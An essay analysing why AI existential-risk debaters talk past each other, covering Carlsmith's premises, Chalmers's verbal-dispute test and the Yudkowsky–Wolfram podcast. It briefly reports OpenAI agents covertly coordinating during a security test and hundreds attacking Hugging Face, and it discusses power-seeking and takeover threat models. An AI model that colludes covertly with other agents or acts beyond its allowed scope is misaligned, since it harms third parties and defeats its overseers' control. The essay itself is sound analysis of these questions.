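# Why public AI risk debaters talk past each other

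## The claim under debate and what it means to talk past each other

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second outcome could happen if people survived but permanently lost control of their affairs to machines. In this debate, proponents argue that advanced AI poses a serious catastrophic or existential risk, while sceptics argue that the risk is absent, negligible, manageable or unsupported.

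Even the labels are in dispute. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reserve "skeptic" for people who accept some danger but doubt its extent, and call those who dismiss the danger outright "denialists". They also sort objections by the type of faulty reasoning behind them, which largely assumes from the start that the objections are wrong. Using "skeptic" for both groups prejudges less.

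The argument was once confined to specialists. In 2015 some 80 people, among them founders of the AI company DeepMind and three future founders of OpenAI, discussed it at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, then a new non-profit, according to Reporter.gr's *Έτσι θα τελειώσει ο κόσμος;*, a Greek summary of Washington Post reporting. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that such systems could escape control. His post drew over 100 million views in a day, according to Mediafax's *Cât de real este riscul ca inteligența artificială să distrugă omenirea?*, a Romanian summary of an article in *Nature*. Within days, American public radio covered the question in Brumfiel's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (2026), and CBS News covered it on television in *Will artificial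 intelligence really kill us all?* (2026).

Some of these arguments happen on stage. In June 2023, Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the research institute Mila defended the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat" against Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, before a sold-out hall in Toronto (organisers' account in Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*). More of these arguments happen on podcasts, such as the four-hour conversation in November 2024 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent, and the physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram. A September 2026 episode of *The Diary of a CEO* brought together the proponents Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with the sceptics Ed Zitron, a critic of the technology industry, and Andrew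 McAfee of MIT. It passed 1.6 million views in under a day, according to Infobae's *Uno cree que la IA nos va a extinguir* (2026).

The rest of the public debate happens on social media and in essays. On 20 September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a proponent, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined on the grounds that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward "zingers and gotchas". Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that such debates are bad for finding the truth but said that this had not been his purpose. The two then argued at length in writing, up to Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, listed as a 52-minute read. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, still found more evasion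 than quarrel in the exchange. If Robbins is even half right, the format of staged debates does not fully explain why the debaters talk past each other.

### The argument, premise by premise

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the proponents' case in six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) arranges much the same case in four steps: capability, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. A version with five premises is enough for following a public debate, and a sceptic can deny any of them.

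| | Premise | The sceptic's usual denial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People will build very capable AI. | Present methods do not lead there. |
| 2 | It will act as if it pursues goals. | It will stay a tool, and people will answer for its use. |
| 3 | Those goals may not be ours. | Training already gives AI the aims we want. |
| 4 | Many goals favour gaining power and resisting shutdown. | Intelligence is one thing and a wish to dominate another. |
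| 5 | People may fail to stop it. | People will notice, adapt and switch it off. |

Premise 1 brings in two troublesome terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though speakers differ on the threshold. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The term has no precise definition, as Singal warns newcomers in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Carlsmith needs neither term because his argument requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Zitron rejects the premise because he does not think that language models, the technology behind chatbots, lead to superintelligence of any kind.

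Carlsmith's premise 2 requires a system that makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that includes what power over people would bring. Zitron objects here too. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (programs that act on their own) coordinated covertly during a security test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. When Soares described the incident on the podcast, Infobae reports, Zitron accepted the facts but argued that companies, not "the AI", had done this.

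Premise 3 concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Proponents rely on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a clever enough machine would come to share our values, but this doesn't establish how often training goes wrong. A sceptic can therefore accept the thesis and still reject premise 3 by arguing that the training works. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, told the podcast host Liron Shapira in October 2023 that alignment "has been basically solved" (transcript in Shapira, *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*).

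Premise 4 rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Unlike other dangerous technology, a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination, as Carlsmith points out, is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Pinker replies that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his letter. This reply misses Carlsmith's claim, which is that power is useful for most goals and does not assume that intelligence brings a desire for it. A sceptic could repair the reply by arguing that a system with small, bounded goals would have little use for power.

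Both engineers and people who study institutions object to premise 5. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complains that the scenarios treat people as passive onlookers who wait to lose control, Reporter.gr reports. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined whether nuclear weapons, biotechnology or deliberate changes to the atmosphere could cause human extinction. They judged complete extinction by nuclear weapons infeasible in the scenarios they studied but could not rule out the other two routes, according to Mediafax. They added that an AI would need considerable means of acting in the physical world, and that people might detect and stop it in time.

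Another of Carlsmith's premises, which speakers could easily take for granted, is that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. He assumes only that people want to avoid losing power to systems they no longer control, not that it is always good for humans to keep it.

A comparison with other species lies behind the whole list. The argument is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People will also control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did not steer the process that produced humans.

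Because each premise assumes the earlier ones, their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the five premises 90% ends up at about 59% for the conclusion, and someone who gives each of them 60% ends up near 8%. Both can truthfully say they find every step more likely than not. A sceptic can therefore resist the conclusion by rejecting one premise or by doubting all of them a little, and the two objections sound quite different in a debate.

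The premise a sceptic rejects is that person's crux, meaning that changing their mind about it would change their conclusion. Zitron's crux seems to be premise 1, Pope's premise 3, and Pinker's, in part, premise 4. Persuading Zitron of premise 1 therefore gives Pope no reason to change his mind.

Proponents also differ in what they claim. In *will ai actually destroy humanity*, Shapira defends three claims: that godlike AI is coming soon, that people will not align the first such systems, and that even with aligned systems the resulting equilibrium is lethal. Proof that AGI is fifty years away would refute the first claim but barely affect Carlsmith's argument, since he chose the year 2070 for vividness and says that the main arguments need no particular date. Proof that alignment works would defeat Carlsmith's argument but not Shapira's third claim.

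### Four kinds of disagreement

Two people talk past each other when each answers a claim the other did not make. To an audience, this can look just like an ordinary disagreement. Suppose Ana and Ben have viewed a flat, and Ana keeps saying that it is near the station while Ben keeps saying that it isn't.

Ana and Ben may mean different things by "near". Ana calls a flat near the station if the walk takes at most twenty minutes, and Ben only if it takes at most five. Both think the walk from this flat takes twelve minutes, and they agree on everything else about the flat and the station. This is a verbal dispute, a disagreement that disappears once the parties agree on what a word means.

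Or they may be answering different questions. Ana is estimating a distance, while Ben is deciding whether to rent and says "it isn't near" to mean that he's against it. The *Diary of a CEO* debate opened with a similar case. The host asked each guest for a probability of extinction, known in the field as P(doom). Yampolskiy called extinction a guarantee if anyone builds a general superintelligence. Zitron said zero, because he did not think language models would lead to one. The answers sound far apart, but one person could give both, since Yampolskiy's applies only if superintelligence is built and Zitron's is based on the view that it won't be.

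Both camps also change the question in print. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy consider the objection that extinction requires a long chain of conditions, any of which could fail. They reply that AI is already harmful, which doesn't address the objection. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and see how much more plausible the story becomes. A proponent of the extinction argument can accept all the benefits in that story without giving up any of the five premises.

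Ana and Ben may instead have different standards of evidence. Both take "near" to mean ten minutes or less, but Ana trusts the map on her phone, while Ben wants to walk the route with a suitcase before he believes it. McAfee's position in the podcast is similar to Ben's. He conceded that OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing its agents and that he had underestimated AI progress for years, but said his estimate had not changed. Asked what would make him call for regulation, he described an AI that takes over San Francisco's driverless taxis, runs people over, and defeats every attempt to switch it off for a week or a month. Soares had already cited the July attack as a reason for alarm. More facts of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how much such facts show.

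Finally, Ana and Ben may have a real disagreement that both understand, in which case they are not talking past each other. Ana thinks the walk takes eight minutes and Ben thinks it takes twenty, but each knows what the other means and how to find out who is right. Pope and Shapira came close to this. Pope argued from the record of existing training methods. Shapira answered that an observer a million years ago could have seen fish adapted to swimming and beavers to building dams, but would have had no grounds in that record to expect a species to go to the moon. They disagreed about how far experience with present systems applies to much more capable ones, and both could see that this was the issue. Shapira says the exchange forced him to change his position somewhat, though he did not come to agree with Pope.

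### A test for verbal disputes

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell a verbal dispute from the other kinds. A dispute over a sentence is verbal, Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, proposes, when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. His test, the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Ban the contested word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
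2. Ask the parties to state, in the words that remain, something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute.
3. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they cannot, it was (with rare exceptions) only about the word.

Suppose Ana and Ben can't use the words "near", "close" or "far". In the version where each draws the line in a different place, both say that the walk takes twelve minutes, and they have nothing left to argue about. In the version where they disagree about the walk itself, one says it takes eight minutes and the other says twenty, and they can go and time it. The ban also helps in the other versions, because Ben has to say "I don't want to live there" or "I don't trust that map", and Ana learns what she should have been answering.

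Chalmers's working rule is that the new sentence counts as part of the original dispute only if settling it, either way, should bring reasonable parties to agree on the old one. Without a rule like this, two people could pass the test by finding any unrelated disagreement.

The result depends on who is arguing, not only on the sentence they argue about. Two engineers may have a merely verbal dispute over "AGI is decades away" because they expect the same machines in the same years but apply the name to different ones. Two other people may disagree substantively about the same sentence. Whether the AI risk debate as a whole is merely verbal is therefore a poor question. Chalmers's variant for disputes about definitions, the subscript gambit, suits this example well. AGI₁ can stand for a system that matches people at most office work, and AGI₂ for one that matches them at every intellectual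 task, including original science. Each engineer then says when each system will arrive and which of them premise 1 needs. If their answers match, they disagreed only about which system to call AGI.

Chalmers acknowledges that the method has limits. The replacement words may also be ambiguous, so the parties have to ban those too. Two people who give up "superintelligence", for example, may well fall back on "smarter" and have to start again. For a few very basic terms, the language may have no other words for stating the disagreement. Chalmers gives the example of a language whose only moral term is "good", where a ban would silence a moral dispute without resolving it. And sometimes the word itself matters, as when a court must decide what counts as murder.

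Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that if a philosophical dispute really is merely verbal, the right response is to declare it over. People who want to end a conversation may therefore be tempted to call the dispute verbal, which is a good reason to run the test before saying "that's just semantics".

Chalmers also describes the opposite case, merely verbal agreement, in which two people accept the same sentence because they understand a word in it differently. Robbins lists "this machine is dangerous" among the points on which Alexander and Pinker agree. Without the word "dangerous", their claims differ. Pinker speaks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints, while Alexander, according to Pinker, puts the chance of human extinction at between one in five and one in three.

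## The Yudkowsky–Wolfram conversation, hour by hour

Yudkowsky and Wolfram talked for four hours and 19 minutes, getting stuck in several of these ways and getting past some of them. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) released the recording on 11 November 2024, and MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) lists its chapters with timestamps. Several listeners also paraphrased the conversation in writing, some of them mockingly, and most of these listeners agree more with Yudkowsky than with Wolfram. The fullest account is a review on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, by someone who already believed that powerful AI will kill everyone and wanted to understand Yudkowsky's reasons better.

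Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence because alignment is hard and AI systems may develop goals that diverge from human values. Earlier that year, Wolfram had told *Reason* magazine that he saw AI mainly as a further step in automation, according to The Decoder's *GenAI is just advanced automation, not a panacea or an existential threat*. On the podcast he accepted that there might be risks but doubted that AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky feared, which puts his crux at premise 2.

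Yudkowsky objects to the phrase "AI risk" because, as the research institute he co-founded explains, nobody would speak of asteroid risk if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth (MIRI, 2025). "Risk" suggests something that may well not happen, whereas he expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. But astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will be years from now, and the comparison depends on people being able to foresee the course of AI in the same way. The conversation reached that question within seven minutes.

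### Computational irreducibility (from 00:06)

A system is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to run it step by step. This is one of Wolfram's central ideas, and he often applies it to AI. The chapters of All-In Summit's *Stephen Wolfram on computation, AI, and the nature of the universe* (2023) go from irreducibility to the limitations of AI in under twelve minutes.

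His standard examples are cellular automata. A simple one consists of a row of cells, each black or white, and a rule for working out the next row from the present one. Suppose a cell turns black if it or either of its neighbours was black. A single black cell then grows into a black stripe of three cells, then five, then seven. We can work out that the stripe will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps without computing all the rows in between.

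Now take the rule that Wolfram calls Rule 30. A cell turns black if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. From a single black cell, the first rows look like this:

```
step 0   . . . . ■ . . . .
step 1   . . . ■ ■ ■ . . .
step 2   . . ■ ■ . . ■ . .
step 3   . ■ ■ . ■ ■ ■ ■ .
step 4   ■ ■ . . ■ . . . ■
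```

The middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, and continues with no known pattern. To learn its colour at step one million, people compute every row before it. Nobody has found a shortcut or proved that none exists.

A sceptic can use this against Yudkowsky in two ways. First, if no intelligence can jump ahead of an irreducible process, then a superintelligence's plans would run into surprises just as human plans do. MLST's title for this part of the conversation also pairs irreducibility with the limitations of intelligence. Second, the sceptic can point out that people already live among processes they cannot predict, so one more system that outstrips us would be nothing very new. The blogger Bill Benzon notes in New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) that Wolfram said at various points that he has long been used to facing computers smarter than he is, and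 that he regards the universe as smarter too.

But irreducibility also strengthens Yudkowsky's case. If the only way to learn what an advanced AI will do is to run it, people cannot check beforehand that it is safe. Wolfram himself came close to agreeing with Yudkowsky when they discussed the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips and turns everything into them. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *ai 90 the wall* quotes a liveblog by a listener called Tenobrus, who paraphrased Wolfram as replying that if you let computation do what it does, most of the results will be things humans do not care about, just as in nature. Tenobrus found the reply hilarious, presumably because it sounded like Yudkowsky's own warning, though Wolfram seems to have meant it as a remark about how the world already is.

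Yudkowsky was asking whether AI will kill us, while Wolfram was answering a question about how far anyone can predict a computation. The questions are related, but even Rule 30 has some features that are easy to predict and others that are not. The pattern's outer edges advance by exactly one cell per step, so it will reach a cell a thousand places away at step one thousand. Someone in that cell could predict the arrival without being able to predict the middle of the pattern. A commenter under the LessWrong review tentatively makes a similar point, that Yudkowsky's argument does not seem to depend on irreducibility, yet Wolfram kept going back to it. They could more usefully have debated whether extinction is predictable like the pattern's edges, as Yudkowsky's asteroid example implies, or unpredictable like its middle.

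### Succession, consciousness and physics (00:20 to 01:28)

At 00:20 the two spent three minutes on existential risk and whether it matters if something else succeeds humanity. Wolfram has also discussed this subject in an interview with The Trajectory, *In a Sea of Complexity, Does a "Successor" Exist?*. They then discussed how consciousness keeps its value and, at 00:33, whether human consciousness has a moral value that other computation lacks.

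If a brain is a kind of computer, and nature is full of equally elaborate computation, then science offers no obvious reason to prefer the human kind. In Tenobrus's liveblog, Wolfram ends one stage of the conversation by remarking that caring about humanity seems almost spiritual and unscientific. Mowshowitz, who skipped the recording and relied on the liveblog, wondered whether Wolfram was saying that human extinction is good. That reading goes well beyond the remark, since a person can think that science gives no reason to prefer humans and still prefer them, as most people do with their own children.

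As the LessWrong reviewer heard it, Yudkowsky wanted Wolfram to agree that everyone dying would be bad, so that they could work out whether it was going to happen. Wolfram kept to whether it would be bad. That is a separate but relevant question, since Carlsmith's argument also relies on the premise that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be a catastrophe. But the forecast doesn't depend on that premise. Someone indifferent to humanity could still estimate the chance that AI will wipe it out, and Wolfram could have granted the premise for an hour without giving up his doubts about it.

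The reviewer sums up several of these detours as Yudkowsky saying that AI will do bad things and Wolfram asking what "bad" really is. Chalmers's ban on contested words works well here. Without "bad", Yudkowsky's claim becomes that everyone on Earth will be dead, and the two men still have something to argue about, so the word was not what divided them. The reviewer similarly suggests leaving aside what an entity experiences and asking whether we would like the arrangements it steers the universe towards.

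The question of what "human" means is harder to dismiss. At 00:43 the conversation turned to brain emulation, which means running a person's mind on a computer. If most people had moved into computers by 2070, would humanity be extinct? One commenter who otherwise lost patience with Wolfram concedes that the meaning of "human" in 2070 needs settling. The answer affects what a forecast of extinction covers, because one person might count a world of emulated people as a catastrophe and another as a success. Someone forecasting extinction can avoid this problem by saying that nobody survives, either biologically or as an emulation.

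Between 00:54 and 01:21 they discussed persuasion, mathematical truth, whether truth is universal or a matter of interpretation, and quantum mechanics. The reviewer illustrates what went wrong with an exchange about quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Yudkowsky said something to the effect that the universe runs on quarks everywhere, whatever people think the laws of physics are. Wolfram replied that quarks have different masses at different energy scales. Physicists would agree with him, but he was responding only to the example. Yudkowsky's point was that reality does not depend on opinion, and he could have made it with rocks instead of quarks.

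Wolfram had a more interesting argument about how an AI might perceive the world (01:21). He holds that space is largely a concept people construct, and that thinking a million times faster could be enough for a mind not to share it. Light takes a millionth of a second to travel 300 metres. People never notice the delay, so they seem to see a whole street at once. A mind that thought a million times faster would feel that delay as a full second and might have little use for the idea of a whole street at one moment. It could arrive at a physics alien to ours but just as valid.

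Wolfram added that its behaviour would still look to us as if it followed our physics. The reviewer thought this should have settled the matter, because people who want to know whether an AI will kill them can ask that in their own terms. I think the argument deserved more careful treatment from both sides, because it bears on alignment.

If an AI uses different concepts from ours, its makers will struggle to tell it what they want. A commenter under the review lists translating between our concepts and an AI's among the unsolved problems.

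### Whether AI wants anything (01:34 to 02:50)

At 01:34 they reached premise 2, the one Wolfram mainly doubted. He asked what it means for a thing to want something, and whether water wants to fall down (the examples are from Mowshowitz's summary of the liveblog). He worried that saying machines want things treats them as if they were people.

They then spent 21 minutes, from 01:48, on explanation by purpose and explanation by mechanism, about as long as they later spent on extinction. You can explain a chess program's move by the arithmetic that produced it, or by saying that the program is trying to win. Both explanations are true, but the second makes it much easier to predict that the program will look for another line of attack if you block one. Water, by contrast, stays behind a dam until it overflows, and it never climbs a hill to reach a lower valley on the other side.

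So part of this stall was over wording. Once they stopped using "want", neither man had to deny that a program is only arithmetic. That left the factual question of whether advanced AI would keep steering towards the same outcome when people got in its way. Yudkowsky contributed to the delay because, as the reviewer observes, he uses human-sounding language for something more abstract. Wolfram eventually adopted the abstract version himself and spoke of steering towards goals. Yudkowsky wrote afterwards that he was glad of the chance to explain "the exact epistemic meaning of saying that X is trying for goal Y", which rarely comes up.

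In between, at 01:38, they had discussed prediction and agency, or how a system that forecasts differs from one that acts. The LessWrong reviewer remembers an earlier argument about this between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo seemed to think that people could train an AI to make predictions and then use those predictions as they liked, because the AI itself would not be acting. The reviewer replies that if people carry out whatever the AI's output recommends, the AI is acting through them. This reply is strong when people follow a plan they don't understand, but weaker when they ask for tomorrow's weather.

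From 02:09 they discussed machine learning as an assembly of computational parts. Tenobrus reports that Wolfram had recently looked into this himself and had found that trained systems tend to reach their objective by surprising and incomprehensible means. Tenobrus was amazed that this was new to Wolfram. But the finding let Wolfram approach Yudkowsky's problem without having to accept any of Yudkowsky's vocabulary.

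### Goals, optimization and extinction (from 02:50)

At this point the two men connected over how AI systems are trained. Developers train a modern AI system mostly by gradient descent. They measure how far its output is from the desired output, change each of its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this very many times. Only the error guides these changes. Many different internal methods can produce the same error, and training settles on one of them, along with its quirks. A quirk that makes no difference during training may matter a lot in new situations.

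According to the LessWrong reviewer, Wolfram followed this line to the conclusion that an AI will probably have at least one subgoal that nobody intended. The reviewer considers this a real issue and says the conversation became a pleasure at this point. That conclusion is a good part of premise 3, and Wolfram reached it through his own interest in what simple procedures produce.

At 03:19 they discussed what researchers call mesa-optimization. Training is a search for a system that scores well, and that system may itself search for ways to reach some aim, which need not be scoring well. Evolution, for example, selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced people who like sex and use contraception. Yudkowsky used the distinction between the two searches to explain why a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text might develop other goals.

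Wolfram pressed Yudkowsky for an exact extinction scenario. In Tenobrus's version, Yudkowsky answered that extinction might come with GPT-7 or GPT-14 and nobody knew which. The two men were applying different standards of evidence. A listener who wants a mechanism with a date will hear that answer as an evasion. But Yudkowsky was claiming that a whole class of systems tends towards the same end, and such a claim can be well supported even when nobody can say which system will get there first. Similarly, a doctor can be confident that heavy smoking shortens lives without knowing what year a patient will die, although the doctor has records of many smokers and Yudkowsky has no comparable records for AI.

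Wolfram then asked whether an arbitrary goal, given to an AI, would on average be lethal. His intuition was that it would not. He suggested that the space of all possible goals is something like the set of all possible mollusc shells, each of which ends up with some role in its environment, and most of which harm nobody. Yudkowsky has the opposite intuition because of instrumental convergence, the idea that the resources useful for almost any goal are ones that humans need too.

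This was a real disagreement, and both men could see what it was about. An average isn't enough to settle it. Suppose only one goal in a hundred is lethal and people build a hundred powerful systems with unrelated goals. The chance that at least one system has a lethal goal is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This calculation supports Yudkowsky's position, but it leaves out whether the other 99 systems could stop the dangerous one. It also assumes that goals are random, when developers are trying hard to choose them.

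Even people who share Yudkowsky's conclusion find this step difficult. The reviewer expects AI to kill everyone because people are bad at building what they intend, but admits to not seeing why almost every goal would drive an AI to such extremes. The reviewer asked why an AI that has to copy a strawberry cell by cell would take over the world. A commenter answered that the task might require decades of new technology and that a nuclear war could wreck the project, so taking over might be the most reliable plan. The reviewer objected that disabling the nuclear weapons would be easier. The commenter replied that governments could repair them or build new ones from stockpiled or freshly mined uranium, so an AI that wanted to rule out nuclear war for decades would need about as much power as one that ruled the world.

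That explains well where the pressure comes from if the AI requires near-certainty, but the reviewer still wanted to know why a useful system would require it. An AI that needed only a 95% chance of a finished strawberry might leave the world's governments alone. Wolfram's question about shells, which he reached in one afternoon, raised a similar issue.

After a chapter on biological analogies, they turned at 04:09 to expert risk assessments and spent less than four minutes on them. Near the end Wolfram told Yudkowsky, in the reviewer's paraphrase, that he ought to firm up his back-of-the-envelope calculations because the two of them did not share intuitions. The reviewer found this exasperating, since Yudkowsky had spent three hours trying to firm up those intuitions. But examples could give Wolfram a much better feel for the argument and still leave him with no idea how likely each step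 was supposed to be. A chain of premises like Carlsmith's, with a probability for each one, would have given him estimates to check.

### What listeners made of it

The LessWrong reviewer was "incredibly frustrated" by the first hour and noticed a change somewhere in the second. Benzon, on New Savanna, places the meeting of minds later, in the chapters that begin at 02:50. He heard the two men talk past each other less than he had feared, and when they did, he thought both worked hard to understand each other. He still could not recommend the whole recording, and guessed that the material on computation and AI risk would fit into about 2,000 words.

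Partisans thought their own side had won. One commenter reports that supporters of faster AI development announced on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been destroyed, apparently without having watched any of the conversation. The commenter points to Wolfram's closing remarks, in which he conceded that he could be convinced and said he now understood Yudkowsky's point better. Another listener, whose post Yudkowsky shared, thought Yudkowsky was obviously right and described Wolfram as retreating into any philosophical dead end he could find to avoid the conclusion.

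On LessWrong, most of the blame went to Wolfram. One commenter called him deliberately obtuse and recalled Yudkowsky saying that he was telling Wolfram the forest was on fire, and Wolfram wanted to define fire first. That comparison has since become associated with the conversation, though the wording is the commenter's, from memory. Others also blamed Yudkowsky. One wrote that he explains his ideas vividly, but that his style does not persuade people who are new to them, and that he stays too long on contrived examples when he should be checking that the other person is following. A third commenter thought neither man was good at noticing and correcting misunderstandings, though Yudkowsky was better at it.

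Yudkowsky called it "a fine conversation" in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He added that he would like to have another with a well-known scientist who takes it for granted that the possible death of everyone on Earth is a big deal, and who presses him on why credible people such as the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton believe it could happen. He said he did not mean this as a criticism of Wolfram, but conceded that it was hard to read any other way.

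Several people thought Wolfram should have prepared. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that anyone joining a four-hour public discussion with a specialist should at least skim the abstracts of the specialist's main writings. Another replied that many viewers learn more from watching Wolfram encounter the ideas for the first time than from hearing two informed people skip the basics. Preparation doesn't guarantee a better conversation, however. Ngo knew the field thoroughly, and the reviewer found his exchange with Yudkowsky more frustrating in some ways than this one.

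### The case for Wolfram's definitions

One commenter defending Wolfram under Mowshowitz's post says he is acting as a scientist. According to the commenter, Wolfram often feels inclined to agree with something but still considers it his duty to pick it apart, so listeners should take his questions as a way of learning, not as statements of his beliefs.

A stronger defence is that Yudkowsky's argument depends partly on the contested words. He moves from the claim that an AI wants something to the claim that it will resist whoever stands in the way. That step is usually safe with people, because we know a great deal about how they behave when someone thwarts them. But if "wants" is only a handy description of an AI's behaviour so far, the step needs separate support. A listener who accepts "wants" without question has granted premise 4 along with premise 2 and may not have noticed. Wolfram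 did notice, and even the exasperated reviewer concedes that without the detours he might never have got near the actual point.

The forest fire comparison has the same weakness as the asteroid one. Asking for a definition would be absurd if both men could see flames. But Wolfram saw no comparable evidence of danger from AI, and they were there to discuss whether the danger existed.

Asking for a definition is worth the time when different answers would lead to different forecasts. That is true of "want" and, in some futures, of "human." The mass of a quark doesn't affect the forecast, so discussing it wasn't worth the time.

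Wolfram still asks what terms mean. In *Future of Science Technology QA January 2 2026 Transcript* (2026), someone asks him whether the law should require a watermark on AI-generated pictures and videos. He calls this "a slippery and hopeless slope" and asks what "AI generated" means, given that people have been removing red eyes from photographs for ages. The definition matters a good deal there, because a court would have to apply it to particular pictures.

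It is harder to say whether the conversation changed Wolfram's mind about extinction. One commenter under the LessWrong review, impressed by his performance, gave a 20% chance that within 18 months he would publicly oppose letting ambitious frontier AI research continue, and a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic. The commenter thought he would most likely go quiet on the subject or remain inquisitive and non-committal. If the comment dates from soon after the episode, the 18 months ended around May 2026. Wolfram's answer about watermarks, a few months earlier, shows that he was wary of one kind of AI regulation, but not whether he thinks anyone should stop building the most powerful systems.

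## Different meanings of intelligence

Debaters use "intelligence" in at least four senses, and the claim that a more intelligent system would be more dangerous can be plausible, false or empty depending on which one the speaker has in mind. Yudkowsky is giving a warning when he says that a machine will be smarter than people, but Wolfram doesn't mean it as a warning when he calls the universe smarter than he is.

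### Success at reaching goals

The sense closest to what proponents usually mean comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They went through the definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had offered and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned this into a formula:

```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)     summed over every environment μ in E
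```

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal. A game of chess that pays 1 for a win is an environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
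- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

The weights are needed because E is infinite, so its members can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

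Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 2 bits and a harder one of 5 bits, with weights of 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A has an expected reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0 in the harder one, so it scores 0.2. Agent B has an expected reward of 0.4 in the simple environment and 1.0 in the harder one, so it scores about 0.13. A therefore counts as more intelligent, even though it earns no reward in the harder environment.

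In this sense the test sentence is plausible, because a system that reaches its goals in more kinds of situation will probably also reach them more often when people are in the way. But the sentence isn't true by definition. If the harder environment is the one that resembles our world, B is the agent to worry about. A narrow system can also be dangerous despite a very low score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores close to zero because it could only play chess, and an equally narrow program that designed viruses would score just as low.

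Nobody can calculate a real system's score, because no program can compute K in every case. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. The choice of weights matters a good deal, since B would easily beat A if both environments counted equally.

### Learning, computing and understanding

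François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC series of AI tests, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how many it already has. A child who plays chess passably after one afternoon has learned more efficiently than a program that needed millions of games to master it. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, accordingly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human does.

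The test sentence is false as a general rule if "intelligence" is used in Chollet's sense. A brilliant first-year chemistry student is less able to make a nerve agent than a slow-learning chemist with thirty years of laboratory experience. What a system can do today depends on both its experience and how well it learns from it. A faster-learning system may still become more dangerous than a more experienced one, especially if it moves into fields where nobody expects it.

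Wolfram's sense is much broader. His principle of computational equivalence holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. This is an unproven hypothesis, though some results support it. For example, Rule 110, a close relative of the Rule 30 automaton, can run any program that an ordinary computer can, given the right starting row. If the principle holds, a thunderstorm performs computations as sophisticated as a human brain's and is intelligent in that sense.

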